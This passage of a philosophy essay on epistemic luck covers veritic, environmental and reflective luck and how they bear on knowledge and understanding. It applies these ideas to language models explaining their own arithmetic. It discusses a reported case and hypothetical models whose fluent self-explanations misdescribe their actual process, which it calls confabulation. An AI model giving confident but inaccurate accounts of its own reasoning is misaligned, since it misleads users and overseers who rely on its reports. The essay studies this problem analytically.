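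Now suppose that the station clock works, but all the other clocks in the station have stopped, and the woman could just as easily have looked at one of those. She gets the time from a working clock, but she is still lucky, because her surroundings could easily have misled her. This is called environmental luck. In the standard example, which Alvin Goldman credited to Carl Ginet, a driver looks at a real barn and believes that it is a barn, unaware that nearly every other "barn" in the county is a painted front.

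Khalifa distinguishes the two cases by what produces the belief. A real barn produces the driver's belief, although a painted front could easily have produced the same one. In the shepherd's case, a look-alike actually does produce the belief.

Most philosophers deny that either the shepherd or the driver has knowledge, but the driver's case is more disputed. Murata (2024), in *Epistemic luck in Goldman cases*, argues that environmental luck does not undermine knowledge the way intervening luck does, and that Pritchard's account has trouble specifying which starting conditions are relevant. For example, the driver could easily have been wrong if we hold fixed only that she is somewhere in the county, but not if we hold fixed that she is looking at this particular barn.

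### Whether understanding survives luck

In 2003, Jonathan Kvanvig argued that someone can understand a subject even if her beliefs about it are true by a kind of luck that rules out knowledge. He imagined a reader who remembers what she read well enough to correctly answer any question about the Comanche dominance of the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth to the late nineteenth century. But most of the history books might have been wrong, and she picked accurate ones by chance. Kvanvig concluded that she understands the subject without knowing the facts. In his view, understanding depends on how pieces of information fit together in a person's mind, while knowledge also depends on how the person got them.

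In *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?*, Grimm (2006) answered with a case of his own. Becky sees a blacksmith's hammer hit a chestnut and concludes that the blow shattered it. She is right, but she would usually be wrong, because the blacksmith normally heats his anvil until the chestnuts burst by themselves and, for fun, times his hammer to touch each one as it bursts. This time he did not heat the anvil. Grimm thinks that Becky neither knows nor understands why the chestnut shattered.

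Pritchard's position lies between these two. In his example, Nero comes home to find his house on fire and asks a firefighter what happened. She correctly tells him that a faulty breaker box caused it. Nero doesn't realise that most of the "firefighters" around him are on their way to a costume party and would have given him a false answer. Pritchard thinks that Nero does not know why his house is burning, but does understand why. He has the true beliefs he needs and got them in the right way, so the impostors nearby should make no difference to his understanding. In another version, Nero asks one of the partygoers, who happens to give the right answer. Here Pritchard thinks that Nero has neither knowledge nor understanding. Pritchard (2010) concludes in *Understanding* that understanding is compatible with environmental luck, as in the first case, but not with intervening luck, as in the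 second.

Kevin Morris has defended lucky understanding even in the partygoer's case. Belkoniene (2022), in *Reassessing Lucky Understanding*, takes Pritchard to be assuming that nobody can come to understand something from a person who doesn't understand it, and Morris rejects this assumption. He seems right, at least when the learner can check what she hears. A child who reads Haiku's account of carrying can lay out six counters and nine counters, exchange ten of them for one in the next column, and see why the method works, whether or not Haiku understands addition. Nero can't check the partygoer's answer like this while his house is burning.

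Khalifa thinks that Pritchard's story about the real firefighter doesn't show that Nero understands, because understanding requires a reliable ability to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones, and Nero only had a short conversation. Khalifa compares two other people, Tommy and Mira. Tommy can recognise a real firefighter but would believe any explanation the firefighter gave him. Mira can't tell real firefighters from fake ones, but she can recognise the correct explanation whoever offers it. Mira has a much stronger claim to understanding, so Nero's luck in choosing an informant is largely irrelevant to whether he understands.

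The story may also fail to show that Nero lacks knowledge. The driver would have formed the same belief when looking at a painted front, on evidence that looked the same, whereas Nero would have heard and believed something different if he had asked a partygoer. His luck is more like that of a bystander who sees Jesse James's mask slip during a robbery. The bystander is lucky to have been in the right place, but he knows who robbed the bank. Christoph Kelp makes a similar point about the difference between Nero and the driver.

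Khalifa therefore constructs a better test. Fiona, a real firefighter, examines the remains of the house thoroughly and correctly concludes that the breaker box caused the fire. A grounding wire had shorted at the same moment. It played no part in the fire, but if it had been the cause, Fiona would have found the same evidence and drawn the same conclusion. Khalifa concludes that she has failed to rule out an explanation that could easily have been true. Reliable evaluators are supposed to rule out such explanations, and controlled experiments are designed to do so. If we still want to say that Fiona understands the fire, her understanding is a "second-rate surrogate" for knowledge, and a colleague who could rule out the wire would understand the fire better.

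Boyd (2020), in *Environmental Luck and the Structure of Understanding*, objects to the earlier cases on other grounds. Boyd argues that when we ask whether someone understands, we assess her representation of how things are connected rather than any single belief. Nero and the Comanche reader were lucky in the beliefs they acquired, but given those beliefs, they could not easily have connected them wrongly, so it is unsurprising that they seem to understand.

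In Boyd's own case, the luck lies in how the cause is connected to the fire. Claudius finds all the houses in his neighbourhood on fire and stops at Nero's. A competent electrician tells him that a faulty breaker box caused the fire. Claudius infers from what he knows about breaker boxes that the wires overheated and set fire to the wood around them, and he is right. But every other house in the city has a new type of breaker box, which starts fires by throwing sparks onto things in the basement. At any other house, Claudius would have heard the same thing, drawn the same inference and been wrong. Boyd concludes that Claudius does not understand Nero's fire, because understanding should enable a person to explain the cases that the person takes to be similar. Boyd compares Claudius to a chess player who sees a pawn capture *en passant* without realising that this is an exception to how pawns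 normally capture.

Morris has a reply that would cover such cases. People do not always distinguish knowledge from understanding in ordinary speech, so when they rightly deny that someone knows, they may wrongly deny that he understands. But Boyd points out that this reply assumes someone can understand without knowing, which is the matter in dispute.

Belkoniene gives a more direct answer. Claudius can explain every fire that really is like Nero's. He cannot tell which fires those are, but this is a gap in his knowledge of the city. Belkoniene compares him with physicists before 1984, who explained the sharp diffraction patterns of crystals by the regular repetition of their atoms. That year, Dan Shechtman and colleagues reported a material with sharp patterns but no such repetition. The explanation applied to fewer materials than physicists had thought, but they had still understood ordinary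 crystals.

The crystal comparison shows that people can understand something without knowing how far their explanation extends, but Belkoniene needs it to show that they can do so even when the explanation fails almost everywhere else. A physicist who had picked another crystal would nearly always have explained it correctly, because the exceptions are rare. Claudius happened to pick one of the few cases where his explanation is correct.

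Belkoniene's treatment of Fiona is more persuasive. As an experienced firefighter, Fiona should have considered the wire, so her problem may be poor justification rather than luck. Belkoniene changes the story so that the city has replaced its old wires with ones that cannot short. Fiona knows this but doesn't know that the city missed Nero's house. She has no reason to suspect the wire, and she sees exactly how the breaker box started the fire. A colleague who knows about the old wire has one more true belief, but it is hard to see how that belief helps the colleague understand what actually happened. Belkoniene concludes that even the fullest understanding is compatible with environmental luck.

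Belkoniene is less lenient about intervening luck and adopts a model from Khalifa's later work, in which the event has two correct explanations. Suppose that faulty wiring and a gas leak both contributed to a fire, and that marks left by the gas lead an investigator to blame only the wiring. Belkoniene thinks that the investigator may understand the fire, but not fully, because she is right about the wiring but has only half the explanation. This reasoning does not apply to the partygoer's lucky answer, which could be complete.

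### How ordinary speakers use the words

Kvanvig and Grimm both rely on their own intuitions about their examples. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2018), in *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, tested whether other people share those intuitions. In five online experiments, participants read a short story and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that its main character knew or understood something. In four of the experiments, some participants read a comparison version without the luck.

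| Where the luck came in | Participants, including comparison groups | Effect on the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Becky sees the hammer shatter a chestnut, though the heat usually does it | 154 | No detectable drop |
| Becky hallucinates exactly what is really happening | The same 154 | Drop to about the midpoint |
| Lightning in a swamp happens to create a man with true beliefs about Mercury's orbit | 80 | Slight drop |
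| A reader happens to pick the one accurate book about the Comanche | 82 | No detectable drop |
| A reader's book is right by chance, because its author hallucinated the contents | 98 | Drop, except for "knows the history" |

A further experiment repeated the two chestnut stories with 46 people, who each rated both knowledge and understanding, and the results were the same. On Kvanvig's view, luck should have lowered the ratings for knowledge but not those for understanding, but Wilkenfeld and colleagues never found this pattern. In both Comanche experiments, participants were more willing overall to attribute knowledge than understanding. Wilkenfeld and colleagues conclude that the results mostly favour Grimm, who thinks that people in such cases have either both or neither. Unlike Grimm, though, participants thought that Becky had both in the chestnut itself. They also distinguished between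 a misleading environment and a hallucination, roughly as Pritchard does, but they did so for knowledge as well as understanding.

These samples are small for concluding that there is no difference. In the first experiment, Wilkenfeld and colleagues excluded 132 people, nearly half of the participants, for wrong answers to questions about the story, although including them would not have changed the overall pattern. The wording also had some effect, since luck lowered both ratings about equally when the researchers asked whether someone "really" knew or understood. The surveys weaken any argument that relies on everyone finding the same answer obvious in these cases, but they cannot settle what understanding requires, because people may use the word loosely when their answers have no consequences.

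### Two adders with the same explanation

Two hypothetical language models, Carrier and Estimator, add in different ways. Carrier adds by carrying digits, as taught in school. Estimator combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, as Haiku does. Their developers trained both on the same text in the same way, and the models differ only because training started from different random settings. Each gives 95 as the sum of 36 and 59, and each writes "I carried the one" when a user asks how it got there. Each would write this whatever its mechanism, because that is how people explain such sums. The example assumes, for the sake of argument, that the sentence expresses a belief, but anyone who doubts that models have beliefs can apply the definition to the sentence instead.

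Estimator's report is false, so it cannot be true by luck. Carrier's report is true, but Carrier produced it by giving the usual human description of addition. In a nearby world, training starts from different random settings and Carrier ends up adding the way Estimator does. The same method still produces "I carried the one", which is false in that world. Carrier's actual report is therefore veritically lucky.

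Suppose instead that training always led to carrying, whatever the random settings. Carrier's report that it carries could not then easily have been false. But the belief that 36 and 59 make 95 could not easily have been false either, and a person who picked 95 at random was still right by luck. To decide whether a report is true by luck, we should therefore look at what else the same method produces. If Carrier repeats a textbook to describe how it found a cosine, and that description could easily be false, its report about carrying is still true by luck. The verdict on one report then depends on how the model describes itself in other tasks, which some may find odd.

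Whether Carrier is lucky also depends on how we describe its method. Carrier is lucky if the method is "repeating what people write about sums", but not if it is "whatever this exact network does with this exact prompt", because in every world with exactly that network, it really does carry. If the method is "giving explanations learned from human writing", it covers explanations about fires and pawns as well as sums, and the verdict depends on which of these explanations could easily have been false. Reliabilists face the same difficulty, called the generality problem, when they ask whether a process is reliable.

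However, the choice is not arbitrary here, because Carrier would have written the same sentence whatever its mechanism. Its way of adding did nothing to produce the report, so it does not belong in the description of the method. Including it would be like saying that the woman at the station used the method of reading that clock at exactly ten past four. That method cannot go wrong, but she was still lucky. To find out whether a real model's mechanism affects its report, one would have to change the mechanism and see whether the report changes too.

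Everything so far concerns the sentence as a report on Carrier's own reasoning. Its truth as an explanation of why the answer is 95 depends much less on luck, because carrying yields 95 in every nearby world and human writing about addition is a good source of truths about addition. An explanation can therefore be true by luck about the model's own reasoning even when its truth about the subject matter is not luck.

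Carrier's luck resembles that of the woman with the stopped clock. Carrying did not cause its report, just as the time did not cause the clock's hands to point to ten past four. On Khalifa's criterion, this is not environmental luck, which would require the carrying itself to produce the report. A third model could have environmental luck if it had an internal detector that triggered the report in response to a carried 1, but responded in the same way to a signal in the estimating route. Most training runs produce estimators, so if this model happened to carry, its report would have the right cause but could easily have been false, like the driver's belief about the barn.

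Carrier has its answer and adds the detail about carrying from what people write about sums. Similarly, Claudius heard that the breaker box was to blame and added the detail about overheated wires from what he already believed about breaker boxes. The overheating played no part in producing that detail of his explanation. So although Boyd and Belkoniene both treat Claudius's luck as environmental, part of it is not environmental on Khalifa's criterion.

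Whether Carrier understands how it got 95 therefore depends on more than whether its report is lucky. Pritchard would presumably say that it does not understand, because its luck is intervening luck. On Khalifa's view, it has at best a poor substitute for understanding, because it has not ruled out that it estimated. On Boyd's view, it lacks understanding because it would give the same explanation of Estimator's answer and be wrong. Morris and Belkoniene are more permissive. If Carrier could work out that losing the carried 1 would turn 95 into 85, it would have some grasp of how its answer depended on the carrying. Belkoniene would also ask whether Carrier had good reason to expect the explanation to be correct, and the fact that people carry gives a machine only weak reason to think that it does too.

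### Learning from text that is mostly right

Most of the human writing that language models learn from is right about simple arithmetic, so one might compare a model to Kvanvig's reader, who was lucky in her choice of books. One might also compare it to one of the children John Hawthorne imagines, who each have a book that names a different city as the capital of Austria. Wilkenfeld and colleagues note that Hawthorne and Grimm both think the child whose book names Vienna knows the capital, and that Grimm thinks similar cases exist for understanding.

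A model differs from both the reader and the child because it is trained on all the books together. If most of them explain carrying correctly, the model would have learned the same explanation from a somewhat different selection of books, so the explanation's correctness is due to neither environmental nor intervening luck. If most of the books were wrong about the Comanche, the model would probably repeat the common mistake rather than be right by luck, as Kvanvig's reader was.

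Luck matters more when few documents cover a topic and they disagree. Suppose the developers collected the one accurate account of an obscure fire but could easily have collected an inaccurate one. If the model's method is to learn from whatever the developers collect, its correct explanation is environmentally lucky. Khalifa could object that this is only luck in getting good evidence, like the bystander's in the bank robbery. Boyd thinks the bystander's case differs from Nero's because only Nero was ever in danger of believing something false. The model is in Nero's position. Intervening luck would require something stranger, such as a model that learned a false explanation and garbled it into a true one.

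Many explanations will take most of their steps from sound sources and one from a bad source. Rohwer (2014), in *Lucky understanding without knowledge*, describes a case of scientific collaboration in which only part of a person's information comes from a bad source, and argues that it is good evidence that understanding is not a kind of knowledge. If that is right, one true step from a bad source need not prevent a model from understanding a subject.

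When a model explains its own reasoning, the quality of the text gives much less protection, because people's descriptions of how they add are about people. A model that applied them to itself would usually be right if nearly all models added the way people do, but the evidence so far suggests that they don't. Haiku did not carry, and the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark examined do not appear to either. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a model that did carry would be an exception, like Nero's house among the burning houses. Better text about how people add would not help, because every sentence in it could be true and the model's report about itself still false.

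## Luck from the believer's own point of view

Carrier's report that it carried the one was true by luck because the carrying did nothing to produce the report. Engineers could remove that luck by making the report depend on the carrying. But if a user then asked the model how it could tell, it might still have no answer, and for all it could tell, the report might be a guess. The report would still be subject to reflective luck, meaning that it is a matter of luck that the belief is true, given only what the believer can find out by reflection. The argument against self-explanations most directly supports the claim that they are lucky in this sense, since its second premise is only that models lack grounds they can access by reflection.

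### Norman, the chicken-sexers and the demon's victims

The exact definition parallels the one for veritic luck:

*A belief that p is reflectively lucky if and only if, judged by the information that the believer can reach by reflection, p is true but the method that produced the belief produces a false belief in some nearby world.*

The believer may have no way to find out how she really formed the belief, so the method that matters is the one she thinks she used. Similarly, a world counts as nearby if, from her point of view, it could easily have been actual. The woman who reads the right time from a stopped clock is therefore veritically lucky but not reflectively lucky. She thinks she is reading a working clock, and a working clock would not easily give her the wrong time.

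In 1980 BonJour described a man called Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that such a power exists or that he has it. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. If his power could not easily have misled him, his belief is not veritically lucky. But from Norman's point of view the belief just popped into his head, and for all he can tell it could just as easily have been false, so it is reflectively lucky.

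Philosophers often make the same point with chicken-sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks by sex. In the philosophers' version, these workers are nearly always right but have no idea how they do it. Lasonen-Aarnio (2007), in *Review of Duncan Pritchard's Epistemic Luck*, discusses Pritchard's contrast between a "naïve" chicken-sexer, who isn't aware that she is reliable, and an "enlightened" one, who can give reasons for trusting her ability. The naïve worker's position seems worse, even if she makes no more mistakes than the enlightened one.

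A belief can also be veritically lucky without being reflectively lucky. Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen introduced the case of a deceiving demon whose victims have the same information to reflect on as ordinary people. If ordinary people's beliefs are not reflectively lucky, neither are the victims'. Suppose a victim believes there is a tree outside and, for once, there is one. Her belief is veritically lucky because the method behind it nearly always produces false beliefs. Reflective and veritic luck are therefore independent, although a plain guess involves both.

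The distinction between veritic and reflective luck helps to explain why internalists and externalists disagree about justification. Suppose a gambler thinks a roulette number is due whenever it has not come up for a long time, and he happens to be right every time. His perfect record does not seem to justify his beliefs, so a reliabilist should also ask whether his method would produce true beliefs in nearby possible worlds. Justification that meets this condition excludes veritic luck, but Norman can have this kind of justification. Accessibilist justification excludes reflective luck, assuming that someone who wants true beliefs and not false ones should avoid methods that look risky to her. The demon's victims can have this second kind of justification. The two kinds may therefore exclude different kinds of luck, and a person could reasonably want both.

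### A machine counterpart of Norman

Reporter is a hypothetical model that adds the way Haiku does. When a user asks how it got 95, it replies that one route estimated the sum at about 92 and a separate route found that the last digit was 5. A connection inside the network makes this reply depend on what the two routes did. If engineers alter the estimate, the reply changes to match, and if they make the network add by carrying digits instead, the reply describes carrying. Reporter can also predict the effect of a change. When a user asks what it would have answered if the last-digit route had produced a 3, it correctly answers 93.

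But Reporter can cite nothing to support these replies. It has no record of how they compare with the engineers' measurements, and no theory of how a model could report on itself. If a user asks how it can tell, it can only repeat the report. As with Carrier, the example assumes that such sentences express beliefs.

Reporter seems to meet the conditions that Grimm and Hills would set for understanding one's own reasoning, since it can follow how the answer depended on the two routes and can handle similar cases. Its reports also don't involve the kind of luck in Carrier's case. If Reporter still does not understand how it got 95, that must be because it lacks reflectively accessible grounds. The case therefore directly tests the argument's first premise, that understanding requires such grounds.

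BonJour's judgment about Norman supports the premise. He thinks it is irrational for Norman to trust a belief that, as far as he can tell, came from nowhere, however reliable its source. One could make the same complaint about Reporter, which trusts sentences about itself without any reason to.

But suppose the engineers tell Reporter that they have checked a thousand of its reports and found 990 correct. Reporter can now give a reason for trusting itself, so the complaint no longer applies. Yet it sees no better than before how 95 depended on the estimate. Similarly, a fire chief who learns that 99% of his past verdicts were right gains a reason for confidence but learns nothing about fires. In both cases the track record is a reason to rely on an explanation, but it adds nothing to what the explanation shows. A defender of the premise could answer that a track record is the wrong sort of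 ground, and that Reporter lacks some awareness of its own processing. The defender would then have to say what that awareness adds to being able to follow the dependence.

### What Zagzebski and Pritchard claim

Linda Zagzebski, who helped to revive epistemologists' interest in understanding, gave an influential statement of the premise in 2001, in a passage that Grimm quotes at length. She says that nobody can demonstrate from her own point of view that she has knowledge, because knowledge requires truth, whereas a person who understands something is directly aware of what she understands. People may know things without knowing that they know them, Zagzebski writes, "but it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands".

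*Understanding and Transparency* (Grimm, 2015) traces a related claim by Pritchard back to this passage. Pritchard finds it hard to see how anyone could have understanding "and yet lack good reflectively accessible grounds in support of that understanding". He concludes that understanding cannot be opaque to the person who has it in the way knowledge can be if externalists are right about knowledge.

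Pritchard's claim is weaker than Zagzebski's. She requires a second level of understanding, and infers that people troubled by sceptical doubts can trust their apparent understanding more than nearly any other state. Pritchard requires only good grounds for the beliefs the understanding rests on. He also accepts that understanding requires truth and a suitable source, which nobody can check by reflection alone. He therefore calls understanding an "essentially" internalist notion, without claiming that it is purely internalist.

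Zagzebski's contrast with knowledge is hard to maintain. If understanding why something happened also requires a true explanation, as most philosophers think, nobody can tell by reflection alone that she understands. The family cannot tell this way whether faulty wiring or something else burned down their house. Grimm adds that reflection cannot establish reliability either. A person may be able to tell that an inference would be dependable if her data were representative, but not that the data are representative.

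Grimm suggests why the premise still seems right. If someone in a coffee shop nudges a table with her knee and a cup spills, a person who understands why it spilled can point to the nudge, whereas a chicken-sexer asked why he thinks a chick is male can only shrug. This contrast makes it natural to conclude that people who understand something always have grounds to offer.

However, the nudge is a ground for the spill because it explains why the cup spilled. It does not explain how the observer knows that the nudge was responsible. Reporter can likewise explain why it said 95, and can even answer questions about what it would have said in other circumstances. It cannot explain how it knows that its answers are right, but the coffee-shop example gives no reason to think that understanding requires this too.

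Mason, in *Agent-Awareness in Reflective Knowledge*, gives a different account of what internalists want. She argues that a central part of their criticism of externalism expresses a desire for self-knowledge about how well founded one's own beliefs are. This describes Reporter's shortcoming well. But if the premise rests on that desire, it concerns what Reporter knows about its reports, and we need a further argument to show that Reporter does not understand the addition the reports describe.

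### Pritchard's argument that reflective luck is unavoidable

Pritchard himself thinks that nobody can eliminate reflective luck. As Lasonen-Aarnio explains, he limits reflection to awareness of one's own mental states, reasoning that needs no observation, and memory of what one has learned in those two ways. He then relies on an "underdetermination principle", on which a person is not justified, in the internalist's sense, in believing a claim if her evidence does not favour it over another claim that she knows to be incompatible with it.

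A fire chief who sees a charred breaker box would have exactly the same experiences to reflect on if he were a brain in a vat and a computer were producing them. On Pritchard's view, these experiences therefore do not favour the belief that there is a breaker box over the belief that he is in a vat. The same reasoning applies to nearly everything anyone believes about the world, including the enlightened chicken-sexer's beliefs about chicks.

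Pritchard also defines reflective luck in terms of possible worlds. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's precise version, a true belief is reflectively lucky if it is false in nearly all the nearby worlds where the believer holds it and which are consistent with what she can know by reflection. Reflection cannot rule out that she is a brain in a vat, so worlds where she is one are as close as any others. The Encyclopedia objects that for every world where a demon makes a person's beliefs false, there is another where a kind demon makes them all true, so the existence of deceptive worlds does not show that her beliefs are false in nearly all the worlds that count. This is a good objection to the argument from possible worlds, but the underdetermination principle does not depend on counting worlds.

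If understanding required the complete absence of reflective luck, and Pritchard is right that nobody achieves this, then the chief understands the fire no better than the boy does. The conclusion of the argument against self-explanations would still follow, but only because people would not understand anything about the world either. Pritchard does not accept that result, since his own examples include people who understand why a house is burning. So when he says that understanding requires good reflectively accessible grounds, he must mean something weaker than the complete absence of reflective luck.

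Pritchard's earlier work suggests what this might be. Adam Leite (2006), reviewing *Epistemic Luck*, quotes Pritchard's description of everyday knowledge as "quasi-internalistic". People can give grounds for what they believe as long as they take certain things for granted, such as that they are not brains in a vat. If the same holds for understanding, the chief can cite the charred box and the pattern of damage without being expected to prove that the box exists.

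If Reporter may take for granted that its reports about itself are generally accurate, it has grounds for each of them. But Haiku could assume the same of its own reports, and its report about carrying was false. Since the assumption is known to fail in a system of the same kind, it is not comparable to a person's assumption that they are not a brain in a vat.

Lasonen-Aarnio suggests that a person's evidence may only have to favour her belief over alternatives that are not too remote, which helps to explain the difference. The chief's evidence can then be good enough if it favours faulty wiring over arson and a gas leak. In Reporter's case, one alternative is that it is merely repeating what people write about arithmetic. This possibility is not remote for a language model, and Reporter can cite nothing against it. On this reading, the premise allows that the chief understands the fire but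 still rules out Reporter, so Pritchard's scepticism does not refute the premise.

Leite would relax the requirement in another way. He thinks Pritchard's diagnosis of the chicken-sexer is "overkill", because her only problem is that she cannot give any reason for her belief, and a reason based on observation would be enough. Pritchard connects reflective luck with responsibility, because people who have no accessible grounds cannot take full responsibility for what they believe. But Leite sees nothing irresponsible about relying on ordinary evidence that one can defend only by assuming something about the world. Once the engineers told Reporter about the thousand checks, it would have adequate grounds by Leite's standard but not by Pritchard's definition of reflection, because the results come from observation.

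### Grounds for the grounds

Lasonen-Aarnio also points out that having accessible reasons for a belief is different from having accessible reasons to think the belief is not lucky. Only reasons of the second kind would eliminate reflective luck. But the thought that a belief is not lucky is itself a belief. If this second belief also needs grounds that include a reason to think it is not lucky, the result is an infinite regress.

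Zagzebski's claim leads to a similar regress. If understanding something requires understanding that you understand it, then it also requires understanding that you understand that you understand it, and so on without limit. Zagzebski could reply that the second level is a simple awareness that accompanies understanding and requires no understanding of its own. That would stop the regress, but the person would then have to trust this awareness without any grounds. Wei's formal system avoids an unlimited requirement because its rule about one's own knowledge goes no higher than level 2.

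Philosophers have disagreed about how hard it is to reach even one extra level. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm thought people generally cannot know that they know something, because they cannot tell whether they are in a Gettier case. Feldman thought they usually can, for two reasons. Gettier cases normally involve false evidence, and a person with a justified belief is also justified in thinking her evidence is true. She has also seldom found herself in a Gettier case, so she can infer that such cases are rare.

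Engel rejects both reasons. Some Gettier cases involve no false evidence, as an example from Brian Skyrms shows. Pete knows that Sure-Fire matches have always lit when struck and that he is holding one, so he believes that it will light. It is the first defective match the company has ever made, and striking it would not produce enough heat. But a burst of radiation happens to ignite it just as he strikes it. All of Pete's evidence is true, and he is right only by luck. He will also probably never find out that he was lucky, and Engel bases his objection to Feldman's other reason on this. If most Gettier cases go unnoticed, having noticed few of them is no evidence that they are rare.

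Engel's objection applies even more strongly to models. A model could reason that, since users have rarely corrected its reports about how it adds, those reports are probably accurate. But users cannot see how it adds, and a report about carrying would sound right to most of them. Researchers found Haiku's mistake only by tracing the computation. A lack of corrections is very weak evidence that a model's self-explanations are accurate.

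Roth, another philosopher discussed in the Encyclopedia, replies that people need not consider remote possibilities that do not come about. The Encyclopedia answers that a possibility a person may ignore when asking whether something is true can become relevant when she asks whether she *knows* it. Similarly, the possibility that a model learned its explanation from people hardly matters when the model explains the sum, but matters a great deal when it explains how it got the answer.

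The regress shows that the requirement for grounds must stop somewhere, and wherever it stops, people rely on something for which they can give no further grounds. Understanding may still require some grounds, but a defender who wants to exclude Reporter must explain why its reliance on its own reports is worse than a person's reliance on memory or sight. Haiku's mismatch is a reason to doubt such reports in general, but Reporter differs from Haiku in the respect that made Haiku's report false.

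### Understanding that nobody can put into words

Peter Lipton argued in 2009 that understanding can be tacit. Someone who watches a mechanical model of the solar system may grasp why a planet sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky, yet be unable to explain it. If Lipton is right, a person can understand something without being able to state the explanation, let alone give grounds for it.

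Grimm supports a similar conclusion with research on children and animals. Susan Carey and colleagues showed infants aged seven to ten months a bean bag flying out from behind a screen. When the researchers removed the screen, the infants looked noticeably longer if nobody was there than if a person was. They seem to have inferred that somebody threw the bag. In Alison Gopnik's laboratory, children as young as two or three worked out whether a block's shape, colour or size made a machine play music. There is also evidence that rats can distinguish causes from mere correlations, and that New Caledonian crows become more wary when a stick moves with nobody around to move it. Grimm concludes that infants and animals can see what depends on what, and so have some understanding, although they cannot reflect on their grounds.

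A long look shows only that the infants did not expect an empty space behind the screen. They might have learned that people usually appear near flying objects, without realizing that the objects flew because someone threw them. The block experiment is better evidence, because the children could try blocks and had to work out which feature mattered.

Some philosophers would deny that any of this is real understanding because it leaves out the mechanism. Grimm replies, as he does about the cook and the onions, that knowing the mechanism only deepens understanding. Thomas Hurka has a different requirement, that understanding connect a fact to more general principles, which a dog that sees a ball fall cannot do. Grimm answers that laws help people understand because they contain information about dependence. Newton's second law, for example, describes how force depends on mass and acceleration.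 Children and animals can recognise simpler regularities of the same kind.

*Understanding, Problem-Solving, and Conscious Reflection* (2019) defends Zagzebski against Grimm's argument that reliable processes can produce understanding that a person is unaware of having. It interprets her requirement as access to conscious reflection. It argues that understanding solves problems that matter to a person's inquiries, and that the person has to reflect on how best to solve any problem that is not trivial. This may be true of scientists, but not of a toddler who pushes over a stand to get a toy, or an adult who adds two numbers without thinking about it. Even someone who has reflected on which strategy to use may have no grounds for thinking that the resulting explanation is correct.

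Grimm's examples make it hard to maintain that all understanding of a subject matter requires reflectively accessible grounds, but they are less helpful about understanding one's own reasoning. The infants may understand why a bean bag is flying through the air, but nothing suggests that they understand why they expected to see a person. A tacit understanding of one's own reasoning would have to show itself in some other way. For example, a model that never described its addition might recheck the tens digit whenever its estimate was too rough to determine that digit. It would then be responding to a weakness in its own method, even though it could not describe it.

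### The feeling of understanding

People can overestimate how well they understand something, which one might not expect if understanding were transparent in Zagzebski's sense. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Ratings were much more stable when people described procedures or the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence about how things work the illusion of explanatory depth. In the same year, the philosopher J. D. Trout argued that the sense of understanding often results from overconfidence and hindsight, and is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is correct.

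Mărăşoiu's *Intellectual Virtues and Biased Understanding* sets out a related difficulty that Carter and Pritchard have raised for Zagzebski. Much of what people seem to understand rests on ideas that biases could easily have produced, and people cannot detect the influence of biases by reflection. A person may therefore be unable to tell whether her explanation came from skill or from prejudice.

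None of this strictly contradicts the claim that everyone who understands something understands that she does. People in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments thought they understood when they did not, which is a different failure. A dreaming person may think she is awake, but it does not follow that a person who is awake cannot tell that she is. The experiments do count against Zagzebski's further claim that apparent understanding is especially trustworthy, because the participants' apparent understanding of zips was unreliable.

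The participants discovered their mistake by trying to explain. The attempt was a better test than their feeling that they understood, which is some support for connecting understanding with the ability to explain. But the test works only if someone who lacks understanding gets stuck. A language model has learned from a great many explanations and can usually continue one without getting stuck, whether or not it fits the process in question. If asked for more detail about its addition, Haiku might well have given a more detailed account of carrying.

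### How a confabulator escapes reflective luck

Confabulation is giving a sincere or fluent account of one's reasons that does not come from the process it describes. The definition of reflective luck has an awkward consequence for confabulators. Suppose a user asks Carrier, in its original form, how it can tell that it carried the one, and it replies that it looked back over its steps and saw the carried 1. It did not look back, and this reply too comes from what people write about sums.

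If Carrier believes its story, it thinks it inspected its own steps. From its point of view, that method would not easily lead to a false belief, so its report is not reflectively lucky. The report is still veritically lucky, because Carrier would have written the same thing if it had estimated. Estimator could tell the same story and be equally secure from its own point of view, even though its report is false. Reporter's reports are reliable, but they are reflectively lucky because it admits that it has nothing to cite. Reporter could remove its reflective luck by adopting Carrier's story, but it would then be a worse source of information about itself.

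One can avoid this result by counting only what the believer knows through reflection, as Pritchard does. Carrier did not look back over its steps, so it cannot know that it did. But Pritchard's standard also excludes knowledge of the outside world, so Reporter remains reflectively lucky even after it learns about the engineers' checks.

| Model and its answer to "How can you tell?" | Veritically lucky? | Reflectively lucky, judged by the method it thinks it used? | Reflectively lucky, judged by what it knows through reflection alone? |
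|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier: "I looked back over my steps" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reporter: no answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reporter: "Engineers checked my reports" | No | No | Yes |

Neither standard distinguishes Carrier's story from Reporter's evidence, because both answers succeed when judged by the method each model thinks it used and fail when judged by what each knows through reflection alone. Yet only Reporter's answer is a good reason to trust the model's reports. The difference is that only Reporter's belief about its method has a reliable source, which is an externalist condition. An internalist could insist that Carrier's story is not a *good* ground because it is invented, but Carrier cannot discover that by reflection.

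The same problem affects the chicken-sexers. In a passage that Leite quotes, Pritchard describes a chicken-sexer who has false beliefs about how her ability works. Suppose she is sure she goes by a visible mark but actually goes by something else. If reflective luck depends on the method she thinks she used, her false belief rules it out. Pritchard prevents this by stipulating that she also has no evidence that her ability is reliable. But people who confabulate usually do not notice that they lack evidence.

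### Weaker versions of the premise

Kvanvig's earlier account of understanding suggests a more modest requirement. As Grimm describes it, a person cannot understand something if, from her own point of view, something is wrong with her position. She must lack reasons for doubt, but she does not need grounds. Infants can meet this requirement, and so can Reporter if it has never come across a reason to distrust itself.

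This requirement is plausible, but a badly informed believer can meet it more easily. A model whose training text included the findings about Haiku would have a reason to doubt its own reports, and would need something to counter that doubt, such as the results of the engineers' checks. Models trained on text about other models may therefore need grounds for their beliefs to meet even this modest requirement.

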